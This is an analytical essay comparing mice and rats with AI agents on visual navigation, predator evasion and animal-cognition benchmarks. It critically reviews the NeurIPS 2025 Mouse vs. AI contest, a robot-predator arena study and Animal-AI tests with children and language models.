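A contest at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, compared mice and machines on more equal terms than in the labyrinth. Mice and programs searched the same virtual landscape for the same object, and had to keep finding it when fog or something else made it harder to see.

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons for holding the competition of the same name. Programs that see well in the conditions they trained in often fail when the weather or the light changes, which is a serious problem for self-driving cars and drones. Mice cope with such changes, although their eyes are much less sharp than a modern camera. The organisers infer that the mouse's advantage lies in how its brain processes what it sees. That doesn't quite follow, because coarse vision might itself help by hiding small details that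 would mislead a network. Still, the mouse's advantage was a good reason to choose it as an opponent, and the organisers invited entrants on the competition's website to "build an AI agent that can outcompete a mouse".

### The same landscape for mice and programs

The organisers built the landscape with Unity, a game engine. It has trees, shrubs, grass, moving shadows and leaves that stir in the wind. In each trial, a grey object appears ahead, up to 30 degrees to the left or right, and the player has five seconds to reach it. The object is about as bright as its surroundings, so it doesn't stand out.

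The mouse plays with its head fixed in place and its feet on a styrofoam ball that floats on air. When the mouse runs, sensors convert the ball's turning into movement through the landscape, which the mouse sees on three small screens. At full difficulty, it has to run 77 centimetres to reach the object. If it succeeds, the mouse gets a drop of water. It is thirsty because the team has restricted its water to bring it down to 85% of its normal weight. If time runs out, it hears a short tone.

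A program receives the view as a grayscale image, 86 pixels high and 155 wide. For each image, it chooses how fast to move forward, move sideways and turn. It earns 20 points for reaching the object and loses one point for every action, so it scores best by getting there quickly.

The mouse and the program do not get exactly the same view. By the organisers' figures, a pixel covers about 0.4 degrees, which is 2.4 times finer than a mouse can see. At full distance, the object is therefore about 14 pixels wide and 25 high in the program's image, while the mouse can resolve it into only about 6 by 10. The mouse's screens cover 200 degrees, and the program's image seems to cover only about 62. This is only a slight disadvantage for the program, because the object always starts inside the image.

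### How the contest measured robustness

Entrants could train their programs in two conditions, a clear view and fog. The organisers tested every program in both conditions and in three secret ones, always with the object at full distance. Mouse vs. AI's *Submission Guide* allowed any training method, including the use of altered images or networks already trained on other data, but no program could keep learning during the test.

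The score gave equal weight to a program's average and its worst result:

Score = ½ × (average success rate over the five conditions) + ½ × (success rate in the worst condition)

Suppose a program reaches the object in 95% of trials in four conditions but only 45% in the fifth. Its average is 85% and its worst result is 45%, so it scores 65%. A program that reaches the object in 80% of trials in every condition scores 80%, although its average is lower. The formula favours programs without a serious weakness, which makes sense for programs that have to drive a car.

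### What the mice achieved

The mice learned in stages. At first there was no object, and they got water at random intervals while they ran around the landscape. Next the object appeared straight ahead, and further away as their running improved. Finally, it appeared to the left or right as well. A mouse counted as an expert once it reached the object in 70% of a session's trials at full distance. Fourteen mice took an average of about 13 sessions to become experts.

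Three expert mice provided the rodent baseline, over six sessions of about 210 trials each. Schneider and colleagues describe success rates for each condition, but the text of their paper doesn't give the figures. The Mouse vs. AI website says that mice trained for a few hours in a clear scene showed "only a modest drop in success" when conditions got worse. Readers can't tell how large that drop was until the mice's results are published. The organisers planned a joint summary paper with the best teams, and the programme of the Mouse vs. AI workshop at NeurIPS listed talks by the organisers on the mice and on the winning programs.

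The test was also harder for the mice in one respect. According to the contest's Mouse vs. AI training guide, they trained only in the clear view, so even fog was new to them when testing began.

Before the contest, the same laboratory had compared mice with a program that used a two-layer convolutional network and learned by reinforcement learning. In a conference abstract, *Uncovering behavioral strategies*, Schneider (2025) asked "what can a mouse do that modern AI's cannot?" The mice and the program both learned the task within a few hundred trials, moved and turned at similar speeds, and came to favour one direction, apparently at random. The mice did significantly better under most perturbations. Schneider and colleagues likewise report that their baseline programs often failed in difficult conditions where mice did well.

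### A small network wins

The winning program also used two convolutional layers and reinforcement learning. Its designers, students at the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City, describe it in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026). They started with much larger networks because they assumed that a complicated scene needs a complicated program, and switched to a smaller network when these performed badly.

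The first layer of the winning network passes 16 small filters over the image, and the second passes 32 filters over the result. The network then condenses the output into 256 numbers and sends them through a gate, which multiplies each one by a value between 0 and 1. In principle, the gate can turn down features that become unreliable in fog. The team also normalised the input by rescaling the brightness of the image using averages from training.

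These are the results for the winning network and some of the designs the team rejected. A residual network has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, which makes deep networks easier to train.

| Network | Average success | Worst condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with gate and normalisation (the winner) | 96.8% | 94% | 95.4% |
| Two layers, with gate | 95.6% | 88% | 91.8% |
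| Two layers only | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% |
| Two layers, with a memory for earlier images | 92.8% | 87% | 89.9% |
| Residual network, 4 layers | 91.4% | 84% | 87.7% |
| Residual network, 24 layers | 81.0% | 51% | 66.0% |
| Residual network, 4 layers, trained on altered images | 72.6% | 47% | 59.8% |

Pham and colleagues label the first two columns differently from the organisers, treating the average as success in standard conditions and the worst result as success under perturbations. On this reading, the 24-layer network's success fell from 81% to 51% whenever the view changed, and they conclude that it had memorised details of the training scenes.

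The numbers fit the organisers' definitions better. Schneider and colleagues mention 100 test trials per condition in one passage and 500 in another. With 100 trials in each of five conditions, every worst result would be a whole percentage and every average a multiple of 0.2, and nearly all of the team's figures fit this pattern. The 24-layer network must then have succeeded in about 88% of trials across its other four conditions. It performed reasonably well under most of the changes but failed half the time in one condition.

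On the same reading, the winner failed in 16 of 500 trials, six of them in its worst condition. Without normalisation it failed in 22, so the team's largest reported improvement is a difference of six trials. At a success rate near 90%, a result based on 100 trials typically varies by about 3 percentage points either way through luck. The contest therefore can't show that the gate or the normalisation helped, though the collapse of the 24-layer network is far too large to be luck.

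The reason Pham and colleagues give for the normalisation, that it makes the network insensitive to changes in overall brightness, is also doubtful. The program subtracts the average brightness of the training images and divides by the typical spread, and these two numbers presumably stay fixed during the test. If the average was 0.5 and the spread 0.2, a point with brightness 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.2 = 0.5. If the light then drops by half, the same point has brightness 0.3 and becomes −1, so the network still receives a very different number. Taking the average and spread from each new image would solve this. In the dimmed image they would be 0.25 and 0.1, and the point would again become 0.5.

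Engineers often alter training images to prepare a network for changes it hasn't seen. Pham and colleagues tried this with simulated rain, fog and darkness, changes in brightness and contrast, and patches that hid part of the image. Surprisingly, the 4-layer residual network's score dropped from 87.7% to 59.8%. The team suspects that the altered images looked too unlike anything in the test. They tried only this mixture of changes, and only on this network, so a milder mixture might well have helped it.

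### Four hours of practice against forty-nine

The mice trained for about 13 sessions of roughly 20 active minutes each, or a little over four hours in total. At 200 to 300 trials a session, they completed at most about 3,900 trials, and the true number is lower because the early sessions had no object to find.

The winning program trained for 1.75 million steps, where a step is one image received and one action taken. The training guide doesn't state how many actions the program took per second, but we can estimate this from a result reported by Pham and colleagues. When one of their networks stopped working, its total reward fell to about −50. A program loses one point per action, so a failed trial of five seconds must contain about 50 actions, or ten a second. By this estimate, 1.75 million steps took 175,000 seconds of game time, or about 49 hours. Since no trial has more than about 50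 actions, the program played at least 35,000 trials.

| | Expert mouse | Winning program |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | About 4 hours | About 49 hours |
| Trials | At most about 3,900 | At least about 35,000 |
| Changed views available in training | None | Fog |
| Earlier experience of seeing | Months | None |

The program practised for about eleven times as long as a mouse, but it had probably seen far less overall (last row). The mice whose brains the team recorded were at least 18 weeks old, so each had probably spent well over 1,000 waking hours using its eyes. The program's network started with random connections and had only 49 hours of visual experience in total.

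Most of those hours may have gone into refining a skill already learned. Schneider's earlier program learned the task in only a few hundred trials. Another of the team's networks, a much deeper one, had trained for just 60,000 steps when it entered the contest's second track, which was open only to programs that reached the object at full distance in more than half of their trials. If the organisers enforced that rule, the network had met this standard after about 100 minutes of game time. The mice needed four hours to reach a stricter standard, 70%, so we can't say which learned faster. But the gap between them is far smaller than the one between a child and the network that would need 10⁷ labelled pictures.

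### Whether the gap has closed

The winning program almost certainly reaches the object more often than the mice do. It succeeded in 94% of trials in its worst condition, while a mouse counts as an expert if it succeeds in 70% of trials with a clear view. The program's success rate over the other four conditions was 97.5%, so it lost only 3.5 points in the worst one. A mouse whose drop was "modest" is unlikely to have lost much less. On this task, the gap that the contest was meant to demonstrate seems to have closed within months of the contest's announcement.

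The gap closed without any new idea drawn from mice. The program that lost to the mice in Schneider's abstract and the program that won the contest were the same general kind of network, trained in the same general way. Schneider had hoped such comparisons would pinpoint "what the brain accomplishes that modern AI lacks". At least part of the difference came from ordinary engineering, such as trying several designs and training the best one for longer.

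However, a mouse's success rate is a poor guide to how well it sees, because performance depends on motivation as well as competence. A mouse that has had enough water slows down and runs out of time even when it can see the object clearly. The only penalties for failure are a tone and a missed drink. The team ended each session when the mouse had drunk its fill and its running got worse, usually after 15 to 25 minutes, but its motivation had probably begun to fade before that. It would be fairer to compare each mouse's success in clear and foggy trials from the same part of a session, when it was equally thirsty for both.

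The hidden conditions were also less of a surprise to the program's designers than to the mice. Pham and colleagues list scores for eight designs, apparently from the official test. If so, the team learned how each design did in the hidden conditions and could use that to choose the next one. The contest allowed this, and none of the programs trained in those conditions. The mice may have adapted too, since they had several sessions in the new conditions and could learn during them.

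The task's main limitation is its simplicity. The object always has the same shape and is always somewhere ahead, and the player never has to decide whether to approach it. Pham and colleagues suggest that the small network did well because finding the object takes only simple visual features. The network can do only this task, while a mouse also uses its eyes for others, such as spotting owls. Schneider and colleagues propose harder versions, with misleading objects, moving prey, threats that resemble predators, or several goals in a row. A program that handled all of these after training in clear air would be much better evidence that machines see as robustly as mice.

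So the capability claim no longer holds for this task, which a mouse laboratory chose because it expected mice to do better. The task, a five-second run to a grey object, doesn't show whether the claim still holds in ordinary surroundings, such as a dim pantry full of unfamiliar packets.

### Matching the brain as well as the behaviour

The contest's second track measured neural alignment, which is how well activity inside an artificial network predicts activity recorded in an animal's brain. The organisers wanted to know whether a program that learns to see well also processes images as a mouse does. While mice ran through the landscape, the team recorded neurons in their visual cortex, using a microscope and a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The final test used nearly three hours of recordings from more than 50,000 neurons. Entrants could train their networks only to find the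 object, whereas entrants in some earlier contests trained theirs directly on brain recordings.

To score a network, the organisers show it the video that a mouse saw and record the activity in each of its layers. They reduce each layer's activity to 50 numbers for every moment, so that a layer with more units has no advantage. For each neuron, they then find the weighted sum of these 50 numbers that best predicts the neuron's activity. Finally, they calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, and average it over all the neurons:

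ρ = (1/n) × [corr(N̂₁, N₁) + corr(N̂₂, N₂) + … + corr(N̂ₙ, Nₙ)]

Here n is the number of neurons, Nᵢ is the recorded activity of neuron i, and N̂ᵢ is the predicted activity. The network's score is the value of ρ for its best layer.

Pham and colleagues also won this track, but with a very different network. It had 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million parameters, compared with 1.4 million for the navigation winner, and it scored 0.1517. A version of their small network scored 0.1451.

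A correlation of 0.15 means the prediction accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity (0.15² ≈ 0.02). Even a perfect model of mouse vision would score well below 1, because neurons are noisy and the organisers counted their activity in windows of a tenth of a second. Activity in the visual cortex also depends on how fast the animal is running and how engaged it is, and a network that receives only the video has no information about either. The contest's score doesn't correct for these limits, so there is no way to tell whether 0.15 is close to the best possible result or far below it.

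Pham and colleagues suggest that a different network won because a mouse's visual cortex has to support everything the animal does with its eyes, so it contains far more information than this task requires. A small network can discard whatever doesn't help it find the object, while a larger one has room to represent more of what the cortex represents. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The deep network led the small one by 0.0066. Two copies of the deep network trained for the same number of steps differed by 0.0037, more than half that lead, and the team reports only one score for the small network. The scoring may also favour depth, because it takes each network's best layer, which gives a network with 16 layers more chances at a high score than a network with two.

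The two tracks therefore don't show a sharp conflict between seeing robustly and seeing like a mouse. Pham and colleagues report that most versions of the deep network scored 89% to 91% on navigation, not far below the small network's 95.4%. Depth alone can't explain the 24-layer network's poor performance if a 16-layer network did so well.

The alignment appeared early in training. The copy trained for 60,000 steps scored 0.1467, only slightly below the 0.1517 of the copy trained for 1.14 million. The networks' resemblance to the mouse's visual cortex therefore can't depend much on mastering the task. An untrained network's score would show how much of the resemblance comes from the structure alone, but the rules excluded networks that couldn't do the task.

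The network matches the mouse's behaviour, but its inner activity predicts very little of the mouse's brain activity. A supporter of the distance claim could take this as evidence that the network works by other methods. To know whether the evidence is strong, we would need to know how well one mouse's brain activity predicts another's on the same scale. If two mice also scored about 0.15, the network would be as similar to a mouse as mice are to each other by this measure.

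### Rats and partly hidden objects

Fog makes the whole scene fainter, whereas a leaf in front of an object completely hides part of it, which vision researchers call occlusion. A study at SISSA, a research institute in Trieste, tested how rats deal with occlusion. Press coverage presented the study as a defeat for machines, as in Popular Science's *Rats beat AI at recognizing obscured objects*.

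Researchers used treats to train rats to identify an object on a monitor and respond by triggering a touch sensor. The rats still recognised the object when the researchers rotated it, changed its size or covered part of it. The researchers also processed the images to imitate the limited detail that a rat sees, then gave them to a convolutional network.

The network's first layer was enough to identify an object in its normal position. The network needed more layers for rotated and resized objects, and it had difficulty with partly hidden ones. Yet Popular Science also reports that the network eventually matched the rats, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

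The design makes more sense as a way to measure the difficulty of a visual task than as a contest between rat and network. Early layers of a convolutional network detect edges and contrasts, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. If the first layer can solve a task, a rat might solve it by comparing simple patches of light and dark. If only later layers can, the rat must be doing something more sophisticated. The number of layers a task requires therefore indicates its difficulty, and a higher number is to the rat's credit. Neuroscientist Davide Zoccolan, who co-wrote the study, said that scientists often consider rats poor models of vision and that the results should make them reconsider.

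He also said that the results force a rethink of the limitations of artificial networks, which often match human vision using very different strategies. But a network that uses a different strategy isn't necessarily less able. The number of layers also doesn't support Popular Science's suggestion that rats see more efficiently, because a rat's visual system also processes an image in several stages, and the article gives no comparable count for the rat.

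The study is weak evidence for the capability claim because it concerns only one type of network and a few objects. To argue that rats still lead in 2026, someone would have to test current vision models on the same covered objects, with the same loss of detail, and compare their error rates with the rats'.

An animal outside the laboratory rarely has to recognise a hidden object from a single view, because it can move. *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* (EPFL, 2026) describes an experiment in which mice walked freely in front of a screen. A camera tracked each mouse 100 times a second, and a computer redrew the three-dimensional scene from the animal's position, as if the screen were a window. The mice had to find a white teardrop and ignore a black one, then walk to the matching side of the arena. When virtual walls hid part of the objects, the mice moved to where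 they could see more and adjusted their movements to how much was visible.

The mice in the contest had their heads fixed, so they couldn't lean or peer round a tree to see better, as they normally would. They could only change what was on the screens by steering through the landscape. The programs could steer too, but there was no reason for them to stop for a better look, because every action lost them a point and time ran out after five seconds.

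## Crossing an arena with a robot predator

Freely moving mice often look before they run, at least when something is hunting them. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with reinforcement learning agents. The mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it got close. The agents did the same task in a simulation. Both usually got across, but the agents ran almost straight for the water, while the mice took longer and more varied routes.

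*A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the arena as a hexagon 2.34 metres across at its widest, with a honeycomb floor of 331 cells, each slightly wider than a mouse is long. Obstacles on some cells create a mixture of hiding places and long views, roughly as in a savanna. A thirsty mouse enters through a door on one side, drinks on the other, and returns to the start through a chute outside the arena.

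If the mouse is in view, the robot drives to where it last saw the mouse. If not, it picks a random cell that it can't see and goes there to look. It moves at about 24 centimetres a second, roughly a third of a mouse's speed. If the mouse comes within 27.5 centimetres, the robot fires its air blast, and the crossing counts as a capture. White noise covers the sound of the motors, so the mice have to rely mainly on sight. Before facing the robot, the mice practised in the empty arena for about four days, until their behaviour settled.

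In the simulation, each step lasts a quarter of a second. At each step, the agent receives ten numbers that describe its position and heading, its distance from the water, whether the robot has caught it, and the robot's location if it is in view. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the water and loses 1 for being caught. Han and colleagues trained their agents for 100,000 steps, or about seven hours of simulated time.

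### Similar success by different routes

The mice reached the water without being caught in 86% of crossings, and the main agent, TDMPC-2, did so in about 80%. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the same 86% for two mice over 230 crossings. A figure based on 230 crossings typically varies by 2 or 3 percentage points by chance, so the mice's lead is small.

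Three years earlier, Espinosa and colleagues had the real robot hunt a virtual prey controlled by a planning program. Over 100 crossings, the prey survived about as often as the mice. The program considered new plans only at places where a closed-in area opens out, such as the end of a wall, because a change of plan is most useful there. In simulation, it had to sample about 100 possible futures per decision to match the mice, while a standard planner needed 175,000. But the program received a map of the obstacles and a model of the robot's behaviour, both of which the mice had to learn.

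So mice have no clear advantage in survival here. Han and colleagues were more interested in how the mice and the agent got across.

| | Mice | TDMPC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings without capture | 86% | About 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Paths that mostly followed a wall | About 70% | 0% |
| Crossings that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of a crossing | 14.04 steps | 7.09 steps |

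A crossing counted as starting with a wait if the mouse or agent hardly moved during the first six steps (1.5 seconds). By that definition, the mice went straight in on almost three-quarters of their crossings. The difference in the share of the arena visited may also be exaggerated, because the mice's 77% appears to combine eight animals, each with its own habits, while the agent's figure comes from the best version of one program.

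Still, some of the mice's behavior was quite elaborate. Lai and colleagues describe a mouse that retreated when the robot blocked its way and watched it through a gap between two obstacles before choosing another route. Mice also seemed to bait the robot. They let it see them, went back toward the entrance, waited for it to approach, and then ran past it on the other side. All eight mice in the study did both. However, the team picked its examples by hand and acknowledges that baiting might just be freezing in fear and then running away.

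### How TDMPC-2 chooses an action

TDMPC-2 is a model-based agent, so like EfficientZero it plans with a model that it has learned. At every step, it does the following:

1. One network turns the ten input numbers into a compressed description of the situation.
2. The agent generates many possible sequences of three actions. Another network, which has learned which moves tend to work, suggests some of them.
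3. For each sequence, the agent predicts the situation after every action and the reward it would bring.
4. Three actions cover only three-quarters of a second, so a further network estimates all the reward that would come later. The agent adds this estimate to the predicted rewards to get a score.
5. The agent generates new sequences similar to the ones that scored best, repeats the process, and then performs only the first action of its final choice. At the next step, it plans again.

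In this procedure, the agent avoids the robot only because a capture affects the score. A robot behind the next obstacle may be more than three steps away, so the estimate in step 4 has to account for most of the danger. The agent also discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a drink is worth half a percent less for each step of delay.

### Whether the agent was right to be bold

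Han and colleagues conclude that the agents show "a lack of self-preservation instinct" and risk death to save a little time, but no agent in the simulation can die. The penalty for being captured is the same size as the reward for a drink, and then a new crossing begins. Han and colleagues made the two equal because water and a puff of air are both fairly mild for a mouse. With such a small penalty, running straight for the water might have been the best strategy.

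This is possible to check, at least roughly. If a crossing takes n steps and succeeds with probability p, and any capture comes at the end, then

Expected reward = 0.995ⁿ × [p − (1 − p)] = 0.995ⁿ × (2p − 1)

For the bold agent, with 7.09 steps and 80% success, this is 0.965 × 0.60 = 0.58. For a cautious agent that did as well as the mice, with 14.04 steps and 86% success, it is 0.932 × 0.72 = 0.67. Caution would therefore have been better even with this small penalty. The delay lowers the result so little that caution is worthwhile once it raises success from 80% to about 81%.

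So either caution would have gained the agent less than about one percentage point, or the agent failed to learn a better strategy. The first seems more likely, because Han and colleagues also trained two agents that use no model of the world, DQN and SAC, and these became just as reckless with enough training. Three different methods would probably not all miss the same large improvement.

The agent's input may explain why it would gain so little from caution. The ten numbers include the robot's position only while the robot is in view, and Han and colleagues list no input that records where it was a moment earlier. A mouse that looks round an obstacle and pulls back can remember what it saw, but this agent can't, so it would benefit much less from looking. Han and colleagues later built a more cautious agent, but they don't report how often it got across.

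With a real predator, a mouse that is caught also loses every drink it would have had later, so the calculation has to cover more than one crossing. Lai and colleagues found that mice made about 27 crossings in a half-hour session with the robot and about 58 after the team took it away. Suppose that a bold mouse makes 58 crossings with the agent's 80% success rate, and a cautious one makes 27 with 86%. If a capture costs one drink, the bold mouse finishes with 58 × 0.60 = 35 points and the cautious one with 27 × 0.72 = 19. If the first capture is fatal, a mouse gets its first drink with probability p, its second with probability p², and so on. The expected number of drinks over N crossings is then

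p + p² + p³ + … + pᴺ

which comes to 4.0 for the bold mouse and 6.0 for the cautious one.

| | Bold | Cautious | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing, capture costs 1 (the agent's task) | 0.58 | 0.67 | Cautious, if it really raises success to 86% |
| Half-hour session, capture costs 1 | 35 | 19 | Bold |
| Half-hour session, first capture is fatal | 4.0 | 6.0 | Cautious |

The session figures are only illustrative, because the 80% comes from a simulation and the 58 crossings from sessions without the robot. But they show how much a mouse's best strategy depends on how bad it is to be caught. Waiting takes time away from drinking, so a mouse that treats an air puff as mild should hurry. The mice instead gave up about half their crossings, which makes sense only if being caught might be much worse than a puff of air. Lai and colleagues point out that, for all a mouse knows, the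 robot has a lethal bite.

The experiment therefore didn't give the mice and the programs the same stakes or the same priors, since the mice descend from animals that escaped predators. Espinosa and colleagues had avoided trial-and-error learning for a related reason. A program can learn from each of thousands of captures, but an animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it.

### Making the agent more cautious

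Han and colleagues then changed how the agent learns, to make it behave more like a mouse. Agents of this kind store their experiences and train on samples of them. The team first tried a well-known method that replays the most informative experiences more often. The agent learned faster but behaved much as before.

The first of the team's own changes, the Trauma-Inspired Safety Buffer, makes bad experiences more common in training and more severe. In short tests, the agent did best when bad experiences made up half of each training sample. The team also multiplied the penalties by 200, and relied mainly on this in its long training runs. The agent now took more varied paths and often followed walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

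Multiplying the penalty changes the task as well as the learning. One capture now cancels out 200 drinks, which is much closer to the situation of an animal that can die. The higher penalty changed the agent's behaviour, while the standard replay method hardly did. This suggests that the agent had been bold because the penalty for capture was small, rather than because it had forgotten its captures.

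The second change was meant to make the agent wait. As in Q-learning, the agent moves its estimates toward a target, the latest reward plus the discounted value of the new situation. Han and colleagues subtract a penalty from that value:

Target = r + γ[Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var Q(s′, a)]

The symbols r, γ, s′ and Q mean the same as in the labyrinth example, and π(s′) is the agent's preferred action in the new situation. Var is the variance of the estimates across 400 possible actions and five copies of the value network, and α sets the size of the penalty.

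When the robot isn't nearby, most moves are about equally good and the variance is small. When the robot is close, one move may lead to safety and another to capture, so the variance rises sharply. The agent learns to avoid these situations, for example by waiting until the robot has moved on.

This penalty depends largely on how much the choice of action matters, so Han and colleagues' description of it as a penalty on uncertainty is only partly right. An agent that knew for certain that going left was safe and going right meant capture would still be penalized. To keep training stable, the team capped the variance at 1,000. With α at 0.1, one of the two values used, the agent could lose up to 100 points for being in a dangerous place, compared with the 1 point it earned for reaching the water.

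The team also tried penalising every kind of surprise. This produced no waiting at the entrance and undid much of the benefit of the first change. Han and colleagues suspect that the method also discouraged useful surprises, such as getting from a dangerous place to a safe one.

With both of the team's own changes, the agent waited at the start of 32.4% of crossings and took an average of 13.89 steps, close to the mice's 14.04. Its overlap with the places the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. Overlap measures only whether both visited a place, not how often or why. The agent still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did.

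The 86.1% may also be partly due to how the team collected its data. The recordings of the cautious agent come from two separately trained agents, one with α at 0.1 and one at 0.2. Han and colleagues warn that combining several runs can make poor explorers look like good ones, because each may keep to a different route. Training was also unstable, and caution emerged only with certain settings. The team calls the method a proof of concept.

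The team also trained several programs only on recordings of the mice. Most failed to reproduce the waiting, but one, which used a method called implicit Q-learning, reproduced both the waiting and the paths. This is another sign that networks can learn to be cautious, so the original agent probably lacked a reason to wait.

### A language model controls the mouse

Han and colleagues also let a large language model control the simulated mouse, to test whether broad knowledge of the world would make it more careful. At each step, the model received a picture of the arena and a description of the task, and returned one move and a line explaining its strategy. Its input included the robot only when the robot was visible to the virtual mouse.

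The model behaved much like the reinforcement learning agents. It entered the arena without waiting, even though its explanations included the phrase "moving cautiously towards the goal", and dodged the robot only once the robot came into view. Han and colleagues suggest that language models may lack something like an animal's anxiety and fear.

The prompt offers a simpler explanation. Han and colleagues call it neutral, but its sample answer included a line about "keeping distance from potential predator locations". The model may have imitated that wording without basing its move on it. The prompt also called for a move at every step, did not state that the mouse could stay where it was, and included no penalty for being caught. The mice had days to learn how the robot behaved, whereas the model started with only the prompt's description.

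The team also ran few trials because of the cost, and reports no success rate. It calls the model ChatGPT-4 in one place and GPT-4o in another, and both are far behind the models of 2026. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a current model would behave, especially one that had practised and knew it had only one life.

### Where the mice's caution comes from

The mice learned to fear the robot from its air blast. When Lai and colleagues switched off the blast in a pilot study with two mice, the animals sometimes climbed onto the moving robot and stayed there. After the team switched the blast on, the typical distance the mice kept from the robot rose from about 25 to 93 centimetres. Han and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a mouse avoided the robot from then on after a single blast, while their agents needed several. The mice may have inherited a readiness to learn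 quickly from such an event.

The wall-following is harder to interpret than the comparison suggests, because at least some of the 70% of paths that followed walls may reflect routine rather than fear. Many animals keep to walls when anxious, and in an arena without obstacles, Lai and colleagues' mice did run along the walls once the robot appeared. With obstacles, however, the mice took a greater variety of routes while the robot was there and went back to two routes along the walls after it had gone.

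The mice's pauses near the entrance are better evidence of caution. Mice paused there 2.8 times per crossing with the robot present and 1.2 times after the team removed it. Practice may still explain some of the difference, because the sessions without the robot came last.

Research on rats suggests that an animal's caution comes partly from remembering where danger lies. *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach* (2025) tested rats on a short track with a feeder at each end and a robot that attacked from a bay near the far feeder. Each feeder gave food only if the rat had been to the other since its last visit, so a rat couldn't stay in its nest and eat. The rats' hippocampus represented places to avoid as well as places to approach. TDMPC-2 could learn during training which parts of the arena were risky, but it had no record of where the robot had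 just been.

The robot's simple behaviour may matter too. In Northwestern University's *NIH Biographical Sketch Common Form* from April 2026, Malcolm MacIver, who helped develop the arena, wrote that in newer results simple predator behaviour encourages automatic responses, while complex behaviour suppresses them. He expected papers with the details to follow. An agent trained against a robot that sometimes lay in wait by the water might have to learn to look first, even if it still lost only one point for being caught.

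## Animal cognition tests turned into AI benchmarks

For more than a century, comparative psychologists have designed tests for animals that can't follow instructions. These tests need no language, so in principle a machine can take them too. Two projects have turned sets of them into AI benchmarks. Animal-AI puts a program inside a simulated three-dimensional arena, and CheeseBench gives language models nine rodent experiments drawn with typed characters. In 2024, language models did far worse than children in the arena. In 2026, the best model on CheeseBench scored higher than the estimate for mice and rats. Models improved between the two results, but the projects also keep very different parts of the original tests.

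### A laboratory for programs

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced the arena when programs already beat people at chess but animals could still solve a wider range of tasks than programs could. Its designers wanted to draw on psychologists' skill in designing tasks to suit a species. They provided seven kinds of object that researchers can combine to recreate laboratory experiments.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version. The arena is a square 40 units across with a white picket fence, and the agent is a ball one unit wide, which children see as a hedgehog, a panda or a pig. Green and yellow balls replace food, and red zones replace electric shocks. Touching a red zone ends the trial. The score starts at zero and drops by 1/t at every step, where t is the time limit in steps, so an agent that uses all its time loses one point.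 If it reaches a ball worth one point after 60% of the time, it finishes with 0.4. Each test has a pass mark.

One group of tests concerns object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. A simple version works like this:

1. The agent faces a blue wall and can't move.
2. A green ball drops down behind the wall, so the agent sees it fall and disappear.
3. The agent can now move, but nothing in its view shows where the ball is.
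4. It passes if it goes round the wall and touches the ball.

Psychologists have given versions of this test, with cups instead of walls, to infants, several primates and four species of parrot.

Passing an object-permanence test doesn't prove much by itself. A program that heads for the last place where it saw something green will find the ball, whether or not it represents the ball as still being there. A program can also fail because it steers badly. Researchers can check the steering by leaving the ball in plain view, and they can make the simple rule fail by letting the ball roll on behind the wall and stop somewhere else. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) argues that every such test has to rule out alternative explanations and allow for the limits of the system being tested. The same doubt applies to animals. According to Voudouris and colleagues, psychologists still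 disagree about how animals and infants track hidden objects. The library that comes with the arena contains more than 12,000 object-permanence tasks, so researchers can at least vary the details until a simple rule stops working.

Another test requires something like a tool. A ball rests on top of a pillar, out of reach, and a grey block stands on the floor. The agent has no hands, so it has to drive into the block, push it against the pillar until the ball falls off, and then find the ball. An agent that only moves toward the ball will bump against the pillar until time runs out. In the hardest tests, the agent can reach the food only with an object of the right shape and properties.

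### The 2019 competition and the children

The arena was first used in 2019 for the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with more than 60 entrants. They could train their programs in the arena but had no access to the 900 test tasks, which were grouped into ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. The first levels covered finding food, choosing the better of two rewards, and getting round obstacles. Later ones covered working out where food must be by ruling out other places, moving about when the lights go out, finding hidden objects, counting, and using tools. The organisers published the tasks afterwards.

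In 2022, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave 40 of these tasks, four from each level, to children aged 6 to 10. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) compares the results of 59 children with those of the competition's ten best programs. The programs rarely passed the chosen tasks on obstacles, hidden objects, counting or tools. The children did much better with hidden objects. Some children also struggled with counting and tools, and at least a quarter did no better on those levels than the best language model tested in the paper, which passed hardly any of the tasks.

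Despite the name Animal-AI, these comparisons show little about mice because the baseline is human. Six-year-olds set a far higher standard than mice, so a program could do much worse than the children and still match a mouse. Finding out would require testing mice on the same 40 tasks.

### Language models at the controls

Mecattaf and colleagues then let three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, steer the agent. The models had no training in the arena. Each model received a picture of the scene and returned a short script, which could include a thought, a distance to travel or an angle to turn. After the agent carried out the script, the model received one new picture. It could send up to 30 scripts per task and had access to all earlier pictures and scripts from that task, but nothing from other tasks.

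The models completed some tasks in the first two levels and only occasionally passed tasks in later levels. They never beat the ten best competition programs, and the children did clearly better on most levels. Since the children had watched a two-minute video, the team tested whether a demonstration would help the models by adding a worked example with pictures and repeating the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on two of them, Gemini got worse on two, and Claude improved on one and got worse on another. These mixed results could easily be luck, because each model had only 12 trials per level (three attempts at each of four tasks), so one extra success changes a score by 8 percentage points.

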